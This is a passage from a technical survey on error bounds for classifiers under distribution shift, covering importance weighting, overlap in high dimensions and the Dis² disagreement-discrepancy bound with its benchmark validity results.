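E[w²] is the average squared weight over the source, and it never exceeds β. With a weighted error of 0.2 and β = 11, the bound is at most 0.28 for 10,000 held-out examples and 0.22 for 172,000. The sampling term is therefore a small problem when the weights are known and moderate. PAC-Bayes is mainly needed when the same labelled examples must be used for both training and the guarantee.

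The multiplicative bound comes from Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*. It splits the average error into disagreement and both-wrong rate, as the additive bound does. The both-wrong rate on the target equals the weighted both-wrong rate on the source, which is at most β times the unweighted rate:

target error ≤ ½ · target disagreement + β · source both-wrong rate + sampling term + η

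The full theorem has multipliers slightly above 1 on the first two terms, and β also multiplies the source part of the sampling term. The last term, η, covers target inputs that never occur in the source. It is at most their share of the target, so it is zero under overlap. If nothing has shifted, β is 1 and the formula without its sampling term equals the true error, unlike the classical divergence bound.

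The multiplicative bound treats every mistake as if it fell on the input with the largest weight, β. If β = 11 and two networks are both wrong on 18% of source inputs, the source term alone is 11 × 0.18 = 1.98, so the bound is vacuous even with unlimited data. At this β, the bound is vacuous whenever the both-wrong rate is above about 9%. Breitholtz and Johansson note that the bound does worst when the classifier's mistakes fall on inputs that are rarer in the target than in the source. Importance weighting would count those mistakes less, but the multiplicative bound still multiplies them by β.

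Germain and colleagues also offer milder versions that replace β with an average of some power of the weights. These versions raise the both-wrong rate to a power below 1, which inflates small rates. With squared weights, the power is a square root, so a rate of 2% becomes 14% before it is multiplied by the weight term. Breitholtz and Johansson did not test these versions.

### Results when the weights are exact

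On both the digit and the X-ray task, the importance-weighted bound was the tightest that Breitholtz and Johansson could compute without target labels. The multiplicative bound was generally looser. They attribute the importance-weighted bound's tightness to the reweighting identity and the small KL divergence that a data-dependent prior allows, which together leave few other sources of looseness.

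The researchers had mixed the data themselves, so they knew that β was about 11 in both tasks and could treat the weights as exact. On the X-ray task, the exact weights reduce the bound to the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for about 15,700 labelled images from the target distribution. The target contains only images from the ChestX-ray14 collection, so each CheXpert image in the source has weight 0 and each ChestX-ray14 image has a weight of about 11. After the researchers set aside 30% of the source for the prior, about 172,000 images remained, of which some 15,700 came from ChestX-ray14. The weighted error is the error on those 15,700 images, and β/m in the sampling term is about 11/172,000, or 1/15,700.

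The digit task is a better test, because both kinds of image occur in both distributions and the weights range from 1/11 to 11. The effective sample size of the weighted data, about m/E[w²], is the number of equally weighted examples that would give roughly the same precision. The mixing proportions imply an effective sample size of about a third of the source data for the digits and about an eleventh for the X-rays, although β is the same. A bound that depends only on β can't reflect this difference, but the single-classifier bound of Cortes and colleagues does so through E[w²].

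The published bounds were probably also looser than necessary. Of the seven values of γ that Breitholtz and Johansson tried, only 0.5 and 0.99 were above 0.1. In the example with a KL of 500, being limited to those two values raises the bound from 0.35 to 0.46, because γ = 0.5 doubles the weighted error. The correction for trying more values would have been very small, since each extra value lowers δ only slightly.

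### How overlap fails in high dimensions

Known weights and a β as low as 11 are strong assumptions. Cortes and colleagues show that β is infinite even when the source and target are normal distributions with the same variance and slightly different means, because the ratio of their densities grows without limit in one tail. A bound containing β then rules out no error rate.

They also prove a bound that only needs E[w²] to be finite. It shrinks more slowly as the sample grows and still depends on how flexible the collection of classifiers is. If the source and target are both bell curves, E[w²] is finite when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a small experiment with artificial data, the classifier learned the task quickly when this ratio was 0.75. When the ratio was 0.3, its error stayed near 50% even after 5,000 training points.

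A few examples can dominate the weighted error. Suppose that source and target have the same centre but the target is ten times as spread out. A source sample will include very few points far from the centre, and those points receive very large weights. The weighted error then depends on whether the classifier happened to be right on a handful of examples. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that a better proof can't remove this problem. If the collection includes a classifier that is always wrong, then with some fixed probability the weighted error of at least one classifier differs from its true value by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4m)).

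The problem is worse for images because they have so many features. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies the same condition in medical statistics, where researchers compare treated and untreated patients with similar characteristics. Its "strict overlap" condition requires that, given all of a patient's recorded characteristics, the chance of being in each group is at least some fixed η. This is equivalent to keeping the ratio of the two groups' distributions of characteristics between fixed limits.

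They prove that this condition becomes more restrictive as the number of features grows. Unless the features are strongly correlated, the average difference between the two groups' means has to shrink towards zero. They also prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups cannot exceed a constant that does not depend on the number of features. For groups of equal size and ratios between 1/11 and 11, that constant is about 2. In a 32 × 32 image, each of the 1,024 pixels can therefore add on average only 0.002 to what the other pixels already reveal about where the image came from. A new scanner or stain could easily add more than that.

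Strict overlap also limits how well any classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs, which gives a practical test. Suppose a domain classifier, trained to separate the two, is wrong on a fraction ε of a test set with equal numbers of each. If it labels a share t of the target inputs "target", it must also label at least t/β of the source inputs "target". Its error is then at least ½(t/β + 1 − t), which is never less than 1/(2β), so β is at least 1/(2ε).

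If the domain classifier has an error of 5%, about what a simple classifier reached on the newspaper and biomedical texts described earlier, β is at least 10. An error of 1% means β is at least 50. In the example with a KL of 500, β = 50 raises the bound from 0.35 to 0.63, which is uninformative for two categories. If the domain classifier makes no errors, no finite β is possible. As with the estimated divergence, a better domain classifier might exist, so the test gives only a lower limit on β, while the bound requires an upper limit.

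Reducing the input to a few features makes overlap more likely. Garg and colleagues note that the weights can depend on the classifier's output instead of the whole input, provided the probability of each label given that output stays the same. As with learned representations, covariate shift in the images does not guarantee this. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff in medical studies, where recording more about each patient makes it more plausible that the comparison is fair but less plausible that the groups overlap.

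### What estimation adds

In practice the weights have to be estimated, usually by training a domain classifier and converting its probabilities into odds. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, an input with a predicted 95% probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19. At 99% the weight is 99. A four-point difference in probability therefore changes the weight about fivefold, and this sensitivity is greatest for the inputs with the largest weights.

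If ŵ is the estimated weight, the error computed with ŵ differs from the true target error by at most the average of |ŵ − w| over the source. A valid bound would have to add an upper limit on this average, but computing the average requires the true weights. The largest estimated weight isn't a safe substitute for β either, because an input with a larger weight may be too rare to appear in the sample. Breitholtz and Johansson recommend their importance-weighted bound with estimated weights when overlap holds, but they warn, without testing it, that even a small error in the weights could greatly affect the bound.

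Some researchers put intervals around the weights. According to *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023), an earlier method that returns sets of labels under covariate shift used heuristic intervals. The paper obtains stronger guarantees for label shift, which requires estimating only one weight per category.

Capping large weights is a popular way to reduce their variance, but it lowers the weighted error, so the resulting upper bound can be too low. To keep the bound valid, a user would have to add the amount by which capping reduces the average weight, which again requires the true weights.

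Estimating the weights can work reasonably well on tabular data with a mild shift. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses US census data on income, with source and target groups that differ in age. The largest estimated weights for its two labelled samples were 4.7 and 3.5, and the effective sample sizes were 75% and 79% of the full ones. On held-out data the weights averaged 1.06 and 1.03, close to the 1 that exact weights would give. These diagnostics are encouraging, but weights can average 1 and still be inaccurate for the people the model misjudges. The samples were also small (roughly 450 and 550 people), and the paper estimates how well a model ranks people but does not bound its error.

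### Estimates where a bound would be needed

Very few studies compute an importance-weighted error bound and compare it with the true target error. Breitholtz and Johansson did so with exact weights. Most studies that use estimated weights report estimates of the target error instead of bounds.

*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how badly such an estimate can fail. Suppose that an irrelevant feature always lies between 0 and 1 in the source and between −1 and 0 in the target. Every source example then has weight zero, because nothing like it occurs in the target. The weighted error is therefore zero, however bad the classifier is.

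They address this by letting the user decide which differences matter. The user writes yes-or-no rules, such as whether a comment mentions women or whether a photo is blurry, and the method estimates weights from the rules' answers alone, so the irrelevant feature has no effect. They prove an error bound for the method, in which the sampling term grows with the largest weight. However, the bound also contains a term for any relevant shift the rules miss and another for errors in the rules, and neither can be computed from the available data. The experiments report only estimates, not bounds.

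In two of those experiments the researchers created the shift themselves, by raising the share of blurry photos from 1% to 30% in one and changing the mix of identity groups mentioned in the CivilComments test set in the other. On CivilComments, weights from an ordinary domain classifier gave an accuracy estimate within 0.03 points of the true accuracy, and Mandoline's estimate was within 0.12 points. The unadjusted source accuracy was off by 1.62 points.

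Ordinary weights did much worse on a shift between two existing datasets. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The source, SNLI, covers a single genre, and the target, MNLI, covers many genres. The table shows how far the estimated accuracy was from the true accuracy, in percentage points, across eight models.

| Method | Average error of the estimate | Largest error |
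|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unadjusted | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Domain-classifier weights | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Kernel mean matching | 5.7 | 14.6 |
| Least-squares weights | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Mandoline | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On average, weights from a domain classifier were hardly better than no adjustment, and their worst estimate was further off. When Chen and colleagues merged two of the three categories, all three standard weighting methods were worse on average than using the unadjusted source accuracy. Mandoline's advantage depends on its rules, which for this task used the model's predictions and uncertainty. In another test, on sentence pairs designed to trick models, Mandoline's average error was 16.9 points with one rule and 5.9 with four. The error fell to 0.6 only when the researchers added the domain classifier's output as another rule, and they had also moved 1% of the target data, with labels,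 into the source.

In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) find the weights closest to uniform that make certain averages agree between the reweighted source and the target, which avoids estimating the full ratio of the two distributions. Keeping the weights close to uniform limits their variance. In their experiments they divided each feature, and the model's predictions, into ten bins and matched the share of examples in each bin. They report estimates of target error 30 to 70% better than those of earlier methods. Their tests on tabular census data included natural shifts between US states and between years.

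In their theory, if the matched averages capture every way in which two classifiers of the chosen type can disagree, the gap between the reweighted source error and the target error is at most λ, the unobservable joint error from the classical divergence bound. For decision trees, a complete set of averages exists in theory but is far too large to use, so the bins only approximate it. Matching too few averages can fail badly. In one of their examples, the source consists of the points −1 and 1 and the target of −2 and 2. The averages agree perfectly, but the measured discrepancy is as large as it can be.

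Other methods relax the assumptions or work from confidence scores, but they also produce estimates rather than bounds. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows both inputs and labels to change, provided the change comes from only a few features, a condition called sparse joint shift. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, estimate the performance of binary classifiers on tabular data. They start from calibrated scores, which match how often predictions with those scores are right and so give an estimate of the error. If a classifier is 90% confident in each of 100 predictions and the scores are calibrated, about ten will be wrong. Again, only target labels can confirm that the scores remain calibrated on the target.

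For images, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also aims for an estimate. It describes its setting as covariate shift but defines this only as source and target having the same set of categories, which is a much weaker condition than the reweighting identity requires.

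## The disagreement bound on eleven image benchmarks

The importance-weighted bound was fairly tight when researchers knew the weights exactly, which users rarely do. The disagreement bound uses no weights and does not need the source and target to overlap. Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis² ("disagreement discrepancy"), builds the bound from a critic trained to agree with the deployed classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target.

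### Deriving the bound

Let h be the deployed classifier and h′ any other way of labelling the images. The disagreement discrepancy between them is

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on the target − disagreement on the source

The true labels can take the place of h′. A classifier disagrees with the true label exactly when it is wrong, so Δ(h, truth) is the target error minus the source error. Rearranging gives

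target error = source error + Δ(h, truth)

This equation is true for any classifier under any shift, but it is no use on its own, because Δ(h, truth) depends on the missing target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the true labels with the critic. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, then

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic)

Suppose the deployed classifier is wrong on 8% of held-out source images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 21% of target images. The discrepancy is 21 − 3 = 18 points, so the bound on target error is 8 + 18 = 26%. Measuring the 21% takes no labels because it only requires comparing the classifier's and critic's predictions on the same images.

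All these rates come from finite samples, so the full bound adds a sampling term:

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T))

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target images, and δ is the allowed chance of an unlucky sample. A target image adds 1/n_T to the sum if the two classifiers disagree on it and nothing otherwise. A source image adds 1/n_S if both classifiers give it the same wrong label, subtracts 1/n_S if the deployed classifier is right and the critic disagrees, and otherwise adds nothing. A source image's contribution therefore has a range of 2/n_S, compared with 1/n_T for a target image. The factor of 4 appears because Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result behind the term, squares these ranges.

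At δ = 0.01, the bound's sample-size term is 0.034 with 10,000 images from each distribution and 0.15 with 500 from each. The number of source images matters more than the number of target images. The term is 0.14 with 500 source and 10,000 target images, but 0.07 with 10,000 source and 500 target images. A hospital with a huge archive of unlabelled slides would still need thousands of labelled source examples not used in training to keep the term small.

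This term does not depend on the size of the network. The critic is trained before the held-out images are used, so the held-out estimate only has to be accurate for one pair of classifiers, whereas the classical divergence bound must hold for every pair at once. Rosenfeld and Garg train many critics with different starting points and settings, then keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. Picking the largest can only raise the bound, which makes it more conservative.

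The bound should never fall below the source error, even if the target is easier than the source. A critic that copies the deployed classifier everywhere has a discrepancy of zero, and the search is for a critic with a higher one.

### The assumption about the critic

The bound depends on the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it by pointing out that nobody chose the true labels in response to the classifier, whereas the critic is trained on the classifier's predictions specifically to disagree with them on the target.

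They also note that, apart from the sampling term, the assumption and the bound are equivalent. The theorem contributes the sampling calculation, and the claim that the bound holds under real shifts depends entirely on the assumption. They think this is still progress, because the assumption is simple enough for a user to anticipate when it might fail. The estimators they compare it with also work only under some condition, which nobody can state clearly.

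Dis² guards against a much milder worst case than the classical divergence does. The pair of classifiers that sets the classical divergence need not include the deployed one, but in Dis² one of the pair is always the deployed classifier. The other, called the critic, must be linear, meaning that it scores each category by a weighted sum of its inputs. Those inputs are either the features, which are the numbers the network computes for each image just before its final layer, or the logits, which are the network's raw scores for the categories. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that linear classifiers on a network's features can do well even under large shifts, so the critic may be able to come close to the true labelling.

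An example with squares and circles on a plane shows how Dis² differs from the classical divergence bound. The labelled source points lie in one region and the unlabelled target points in another, and a straight line separates the two regions. This makes the classical divergence as large as it can be, so its bound is vacuous for every classifier. A critic in Dis² is more constrained, because its line must also classify the source points the same way as the deployed classifier. For one deployed classifier, any such line disagrees with it on at most about half of the target points, so the error bound is about 50%. For another, a line can agree with it on every source point and disagree on every target point, so the bound is 100%. A vacuous bound is reasonable in the second case, because a very simple rule that fits all the labelled data would, if true, make every target prediction wrong.

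The argument also needs a single labelling rule for both distributions. Source and target don't have to overlap, but where they do, the same image must have the same label in both. *ODD* notes this requirement and derives a more general bound that includes λ, the joint error from the classical formula. In the earlier case of flipped labels on identical-looking images, any critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on source and target, so the discrepancy is zero and the bound is the source error plus the sampling term. A classifier with 5% source error would get a bound of about 5% plus that term, although its true target error is 95%.

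### Training the critic

On source images, training the critic is ordinary classification, with the deployed classifier's predictions as the labels. On target images the critic has to avoid those predictions, which is less straightforward with more than two categories. Rosenfeld and Garg use the loss

log(1 + exp(score of the avoided label − average score of the other labels)) / log 2

which falls as the critic's score for the deployed classifier's label drops below its average score for the rest.

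The choice of loss affects safety, since a badly trained critic finds too little disagreement and makes the bound too low. Across their benchmarks this loss gave an average discrepancy of 0.332 on held-out data. A similar loss from earlier work gave 0.322, and a cruder one, which reverses the usual training objective, gave only 0.169. A bound built on the crude loss would have been about 16 points lower on average, for no reason except poor optimisation. (Later researchers found flaws in the better loss as well.)

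The same comparison shows how much the critics overfit. Their average discrepancy on the images used to train them was 0.833, two and a half times the held-out figure. This doesn't make the calculation wrong, because the bound uses only the held-out figure. But it suggests that critics trained on more target images might find larger held-out discrepancies, and that the published bounds may be tight partly because the critics had too little training data.

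### Thirty shifts, and probably no hospitals

Rosenfeld and Garg list eleven datasets. Besides FMoW and Camelyon17, these include two sets of small colour photos (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100), three collections that mix photographs with other kinds of picture (OfficeHome, DomainNet and VisDA), and four BREEDS tasks built from the large photo collection ImageNet. Each BREEDS category covers several kinds of object, and the source and target can contain different kinds, as if a classifier learned "dog" from terriers and then had to recognise poodles.

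Rosenfeld and Garg's list of targets includes the unshifted test set of every dataset. Counting these would have made the method look better, because a bound easily stays above the error when there is no shift, but the published results suggest that they were left out. The validity rate of 98.89% for ordinary training is 89 out of 90, and the other rates fit the same total, which is 30 shifts times three training methods. *ODD*, which reuses the data that Rosenfeld and Garg released, lists 30 shifts from ten datasets, with no unshifted test sets and no Camelyon17. So the main results probably leave out Camelyon17, the hospital data, although it is one of the eleven datasets.

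The 30 shifts fall into four kinds:

| Kind of shift | Number | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption | 7 | Frost, fog, blur, spatter and similar effects on CIFAR photos |
| New collection of the same kind of image | 7 | Repeat collections of CIFAR10 and ImageNet photos; later years of FMoW satellite images |
| New kinds of object within each category | 8 | BREEDS, in half of the cases with a repeat collection as well |
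| Change of medium | 8 | Photos to paintings, sketches or clip art; product photos to everyday ones; computer renderings to photos |

Only the seven new collections are purely natural shifts. Of these, the two FMoW shifts are the closest to a deployment.

Each shift has networks from five training methods. One trains on source data alone. BN-adapt also adjusts the network's internal normalisation to the target images, and FixMatch also trains on the network's own confident guesses for target images. DANN and CDAN are domain-adversarial, meaning they train the network to make its features for source and target images indistinguishable. Rosenfeld and Garg expected Dis² to be less reliable for these two and report them separately. Below, "ordinary" refers to the other three methods.

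### The estimators used for comparison

The study compares Dis² with four methods that estimate accuracy from the network's confidence, after adjusting that confidence to be calibrated on source data.

Average Confidence (AC) estimates accuracy as the average probability that the network assigns to its chosen label over all target images. Difference of Confidences (DoC) estimates accuracy as the source accuracy minus the drop in average confidence from source to target. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), described earlier, estimates error as the share of target images whose confidence falls below a cut-off set on source data. Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) pairs each target prediction with a label from the source data to minimize the total mismatch, and takes the average mismatch as the error.

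The last method penalises a network when the mix of categories it predicts differs from the mix in the source data. If half the source images show tumour and the network calls 80% of the target images tumour, at least 30% of its predictions are paired with the wrong label, however confident the network is.

### Validity and tightness

The table gives the results at δ = 0.01. The average miss is how far a method's figure fell below the true error, averaged over the shifts where the method was invalid.

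| Method | Validity, ordinary | Mean gap, ordinary | Average miss, ordinary | Validity, adversarial | Mean gap, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.0% | 0.109 | 0.119 | 3.3% | 0.109 |
| DoC | 16.7% | 0.106 | 0.124 | 1.7% | 0.108 |
| ATC | 28.9% | 0.067 | 0.082 | 13.3% | 0.085 |
| COT | 25.5% | 0.070 | 0.086 | 16.7% | 0.081 |
| Dis², features | 100% | 0.281 | none | 100% | 0.192 |
| Dis², logits | 98.9% | 0.149 | 0.001 | 75.0% | 0.095 |
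| Dis², logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.089 | 0.077 | 43.3% | 0.064 |

The estimators came closer to the true error on average, but they underestimated it on 71 to 90% of the ordinary shifts. Dis² with logits underestimated it once in 90 shifts, by a tenth of a percentage point.

The bound's average gap of 15 points is still large. A classifier with a true error of 10% would typically get a bound of about 25%. If a user's limit were 20%, a bound with the average gap would approve only classifiers whose true error was 5% or lower. Rosenfeld and Garg describe the bounds as consistently non-vacuous, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%, but they don't report how often the bound would have allowed a sound deployment under a fixed error limit. When the bound was computed with features, the average gap was 28 points, which is too wide for most purposes.

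*ODD* reran the method on the same shifts plus one involving text and got similar figures for the logits, with 98.9% validity and a mean gap of 0.153. The version without the sampling term was less stable, with 68% validity on ordinary training in the rerun compared with 76% originally.

### How much the sampling term contributes

The sampling term appears to account for most of the gap between the bound and the true error. With ordinary training and logits, the bound including the term averaged about 15 points above the true error. Without the term, some results were above the true error and others below, and the published averages imply that the bound was about 5 points too high on average. If the results with and without the term use the same critics, the term added about 10 points on average, or two thirds of the gap. Samples of 1,200 images from each distribution would give a term of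 about this size. Some BREEDS targets have as few as 68 images, which makes the term at least 18 points for them, however large the source sample is.

More data would shrink this part of the gap. An inequality that takes the observed variability into account could also make it much smaller. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable data possible, but here most source images contribute exactly zero, because the deployed classifier is right and the critic agrees.

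But the sampling term may also keep the bound valid. Without it, about a quarter of the ordinary results were too low, by nearly 8 points on average. Sampling noise could explain this if the failures were mostly on the smallest target sets. Otherwise, the critic must sometimes have found less disagreement than the true labels would show, and the sampling term made up the difference. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If the second is, a hospital with 100,000 images would get a tighter but less reliable bound than the benchmarks did, unless the extra images also produced stronger critics.

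Rosenfeld and Garg show a similar tradeoff when they deliberately weaken the critic by keeping only a fraction of the features' principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. As they keep fewer components, the bound gets lower and eventually becomes invalid on a large share of the shifts.

They tried to detect this point without labels by watching how the critic trains. When the critic has enough information, its agreement with the classifier on source data rises quickly to a maximum. When it has too little, the agreement climbs slowly and unevenly. Their validity score divides the highest agreement by the sum of all rises and falls up to that point, counting the starting value as a rise from zero, so a climb with no falls scores 1. If agreement starts at 0.60, rises to 0.90, drops to 0.80 and then peaks at 0.95, the sum is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.15 and the score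 is 0.95 / 1.15 = 0.83.

Keeping only bounds that score above 0.95 reduced the mean gap from 0.15 to 0.14 and validity from 99% to 96%. A threshold of 0.9 gave a gap of 0.13 and validity of 88%, and a threshold of 0.8 gave 0.10 and 73%. The score is informative about tightness, but the 0.8 threshold lowers validity by 26 percentage points while reducing the mean gap by only 0.05.

### Why domain-adversarial training breaks the bound

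With domain-adversarial training, the Dis² bound on logits was valid for only 45 of 60 results, and Rosenfeld and Garg had a reason to expect this. If a critic agrees with the deployed classifier on most source images but disagrees on many target images, their agreement helps tell which distribution an image came from. On an equal mix of source and target images, guessing "source" when they agree and "target" when they don't is right (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, where Δ is the disagreement rate on target images minus the rate on source images.

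DANN and CDAN train the network to make its source and target features indistinguishable. If no domain classifier can tell them apart with more than 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points. But the network may have aligned the wrong categories, for example by placing the features of target cats where those of source dogs were. The target error can then be very high even though the critic's discrepancy is small. The classical bound has a similar problem, because training to shrink the divergence can increase the joint error, which users can't observe.

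The misses averaged 4.8 points, about half the estimators' average on the same networks. On features, Dis² was valid for all 60 results, with a mean gap of 0.192. A user can therefore address this failure, but only if they know how the developer trained the network, and a hospital that buys a finished classifier may not.

### Confidence-based estimation in 2025 and 2026

Estimators have improved since, though researchers mostly don't evaluate them as bounds. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve scores that use only a network's outputs. Some measure confidence, and others measure dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions spread across the categories. A network that labels every satellite image "car park" with 99% confidence has very low dispersity but would get an excellent AC score.

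Scores that combine confidence and variety generally did best. The most robust was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, which is large when predictions are both confident and varied. ATC and DoC did well on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted ImageNet images, but were weaker for some networks on a dataset of bird species and on a version of ImageNet with changes based on 3D geometry. Deng and colleagues also warn that the combined scores may perform poorly when some categories are much more common than others, which is normal in medicine.

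Scores such as the nuclear norm are judged by how closely they track accuracy across many test sets. Like the divergence, they help to rank shifts but do not give an error rate. Converting a nuclear norm of 0.7 into an error rate takes labelled data from other shifts, and the result would still be an estimate that could understate the true error.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) help explain AC's optimism in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. They show that AC tends to overstate accuracy when the mix of labels the network predicts differs from the true mix. AC in effect uses the network's own labels as its reference, so it doesn't detect a systematic bias towards one category. They replace that reference with the mix of labels in the training data, much as COT does, and add a threshold that limits the influence of unusual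 outputs. On measured radar data, the two versions of their method consistently beat the other label-free methods they tested.

This repair can overestimate the error when the true class mix changes. If the training data are half tumour but 80% of a new hospital's patches are tumour, a classifier that labels every patch correctly and with full confidence would get an estimated error of 30%.

Zang and colleagues also describe a weakness in the more common method, which trains a second network the same way as the first and counts how often the two disagree. Networks with the same data and design tend to make the same mistakes, and those mistakes don't show up as disagreements. The critic in Dis² avoids this problem because it is trained to disagree.

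### Shifting the estimators to the safe side

A simple way to get a safe number from an estimator is to add a margin to it. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on the ordinary networks. For a desired validity rate of 90, 95 or 99%, they found the fixed margin, or the multiplier, that achieved it on all the datasets except one, then applied it to the one left out. They repeated this for each dataset.

| Method, with a fixed margin | Desired validity | Validity achieved | Mean gap | Average miss |
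|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 90% | 90.0% | 0.117 | 0.072 |
| ATC | 95% | 94.4% | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| ATC | 99% | 97.8% | 0.309 | 0.127 |
| COT | 95% | 94.4% | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| COT | 99% | 95.6% | 0.232 | 0.048 |
| Dis², logits, no margin | | 98.9% | 0.150 | 0.001 |

This comparison is closer than the earlier one. Dis² was valid on 89 results. ATC with a margin was equally tight but valid on 85, and COT with a margin was slightly tighter and also valid on 85. The methods differ mainly in how far off they are when they fail. When ATC with a margin underestimated the error, it did so by almost 9 points, so a classifier could easily exceed a hospital's error limit without anyone noticing.

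Pushing the estimators towards 99% validity made them very loose, because a fixed margin must be wide enough for the worst shift but applies to every shift. With such a margin, AC had a mean gap of 0.465. Dis² at the stricter setting of δ = 0.001 had a mean gap of 0.174 and was valid on all 90 results. An estimator with a margin would therefore be tighter for users who can accept one failure in ten, but Dis² is better for those who can't.

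The margins also require labels from other shifted datasets. Dis² in principle does not, but Rosenfeld and Garg preferred logits to features after seeing on labelled benchmarks that logits gave tighter bounds that stayed valid. They also had an independent reason, since trained networks tend to concentrate their information in about as many directions as there are categories. Still, the 98.9% is probably slightly optimistic as a prediction for new shifts.

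### Proving the assumption after the fact

With the target labels in hand, researchers can check the critic against the truth. Rosenfeld and Garg reverse the derivation to get a test. If the observed target error is at most

source error + Δ(h, critic) − √(2 · (n_S + n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (n_S · n_T))

then the assumption must hold for that shift, except with probability δ. They set δ at one in a million and left out the shifts with fewer than 500 target images, which removed slightly over a fifth of the total. Among the rest, the test proved the assumption for 55.7% with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits. These rates correspond to 39 and 18 out of 70.

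That is unusually strong evidence for this field, where most assumptions can't be proved on even one real dataset. But the test can succeed only where the bound is loose. With 10,000 images from each distribution, the last term is 0.074, so to pass, the bound without its sampling term must be more than 7 points above the true error. With 500 from each, the gap must be more than 33 points. The features pass more often than the logits because their bounds are looser. The assumption may well be true on the shifts where Dis² was tight enough to be interesting, but the test cannot prove it there.

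Failing the test does not show that the assumption is false. Rosenfeld and Garg say that the only rigorous way to show this is to find that the bound fails on significantly more than a fraction δ of the shifts. The bound did not fail that often on the ordinary networks. On the domain-adversarial networks with logits, it failed on 15 of 60 shifts, when a 1% failure rate would give fewer than one, so the assumption was clearly false for a good share of those shifts.

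### What ninety results can show about a 1% failure rate

Rosenfeld and Garg write that the bound holds "effectively 100% of the time" on ordinary networks. The 1% in the theorem is the chance of drawing an unlucky sample on one given shift. Users care more about the chance that the bound fails on the next shift they encounter, and 90 results give only a rough estimate of that chance. If all 90 were independent, one failure would be consistent with a true failure rate from almost zero to about 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 independent shifts without a failure.

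The results are also not independent. Each shift appears three times, with three networks that share images, labels and architecture. If the three always passed or failed together, there would be only 30 independent results, and one failure in 30 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%. The real uncertainty lies between this case and full independence. Twelve of the 30 shifts also come from the four BREEDS tasks, which all use ImageNet photos and the same type of network.

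No number of benchmark shifts would show how well the bound works for a user whose data look different. Almost a quarter of the 30 shifts are artificial corruptions, and another eight are changes such as photos to sketches, which few deployed classifiers would face. A labelled set from the user's own field would be more informative than a dozen more sketch benchmarks.

There is even less evidence on how Dis² compares with other bounds. Rosenfeld and Garg call the classical divergence bounds usually vacuous and often intractable. The classical theory supports them on both points, but they did not compute a divergence bound on the benchmarks, and their only direct comparison is the drawing of squares and circles. They didn't compute an importance-weighted bound either, although some of Breitholtz and Johansson's bounds had come out below 1. The eleven benchmarks therefore compare Dis² only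 with estimators, which were never meant to be bounds, so they don't show whether it improves on the bounds it was designed to replace.

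## Two later revisions of the disagreement bound

The Dis² bound depends on how much disagreement the critic finds, and two 2025 papers change the critic's training in opposite directions. Mishra and Liu, in *ODD*, argue that the critic disagrees too much on inputs that source and target share, and they reduce its disagreement there. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the usual training can miss the worst-case critic, and they propose a way to train a stronger one.

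### Discounting the inputs that both distributions share

The invented tissue patches from earlier illustrate Mishra and Liu's objection. At the old hospital 60% of patches are dark, at the new one 84%, and the classifier calls every dark patch a tumour. A critic that calls every patch normal disagrees with it on 60% of the source and 84% of the target, a discrepancy of 24 points. Since the classifier is wrong on 20% of source patches, the Dis² bound is 44% before the sampling term, while the true error under covariate shift was 23%. The critic looks implausible here, because the old hospital has labels for many dark patches and the classifier was right on three quarters of them.

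Mishra and Liu describe this as a competition. In the region of overlap, meaning inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions, the source half of the training objective rewards agreement and the target half rewards disagreement. Their method, called ODD for "overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy", tips the balance towards agreement:

1. Train a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target examples.
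2. For every target example, record the probability that it assigns to "target". This is low for examples that could just as well have come from the source.
3. Train the critic as in Dis², but multiply each target example's reward for disagreement by that probability.
4. Put the new critic into the bound.

For a dark patch the probability is 0.84/(0.84 + 0.60), or 58%. This shrinks the reward for disagreeing on dark patches from 0.84 to 0.49, which is less than the 0.60 penalty for disagreeing on the source. The critic therefore agrees with the classifier everywhere, so the discrepancy is zero and the bound falls from 44% to 20%, which is three points too low.

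More generally, with two categories and an accurate domain classifier, the worst possible critic disagrees on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. The ODD critic disagrees only when an input's source frequency is below about 62% of its target frequency.

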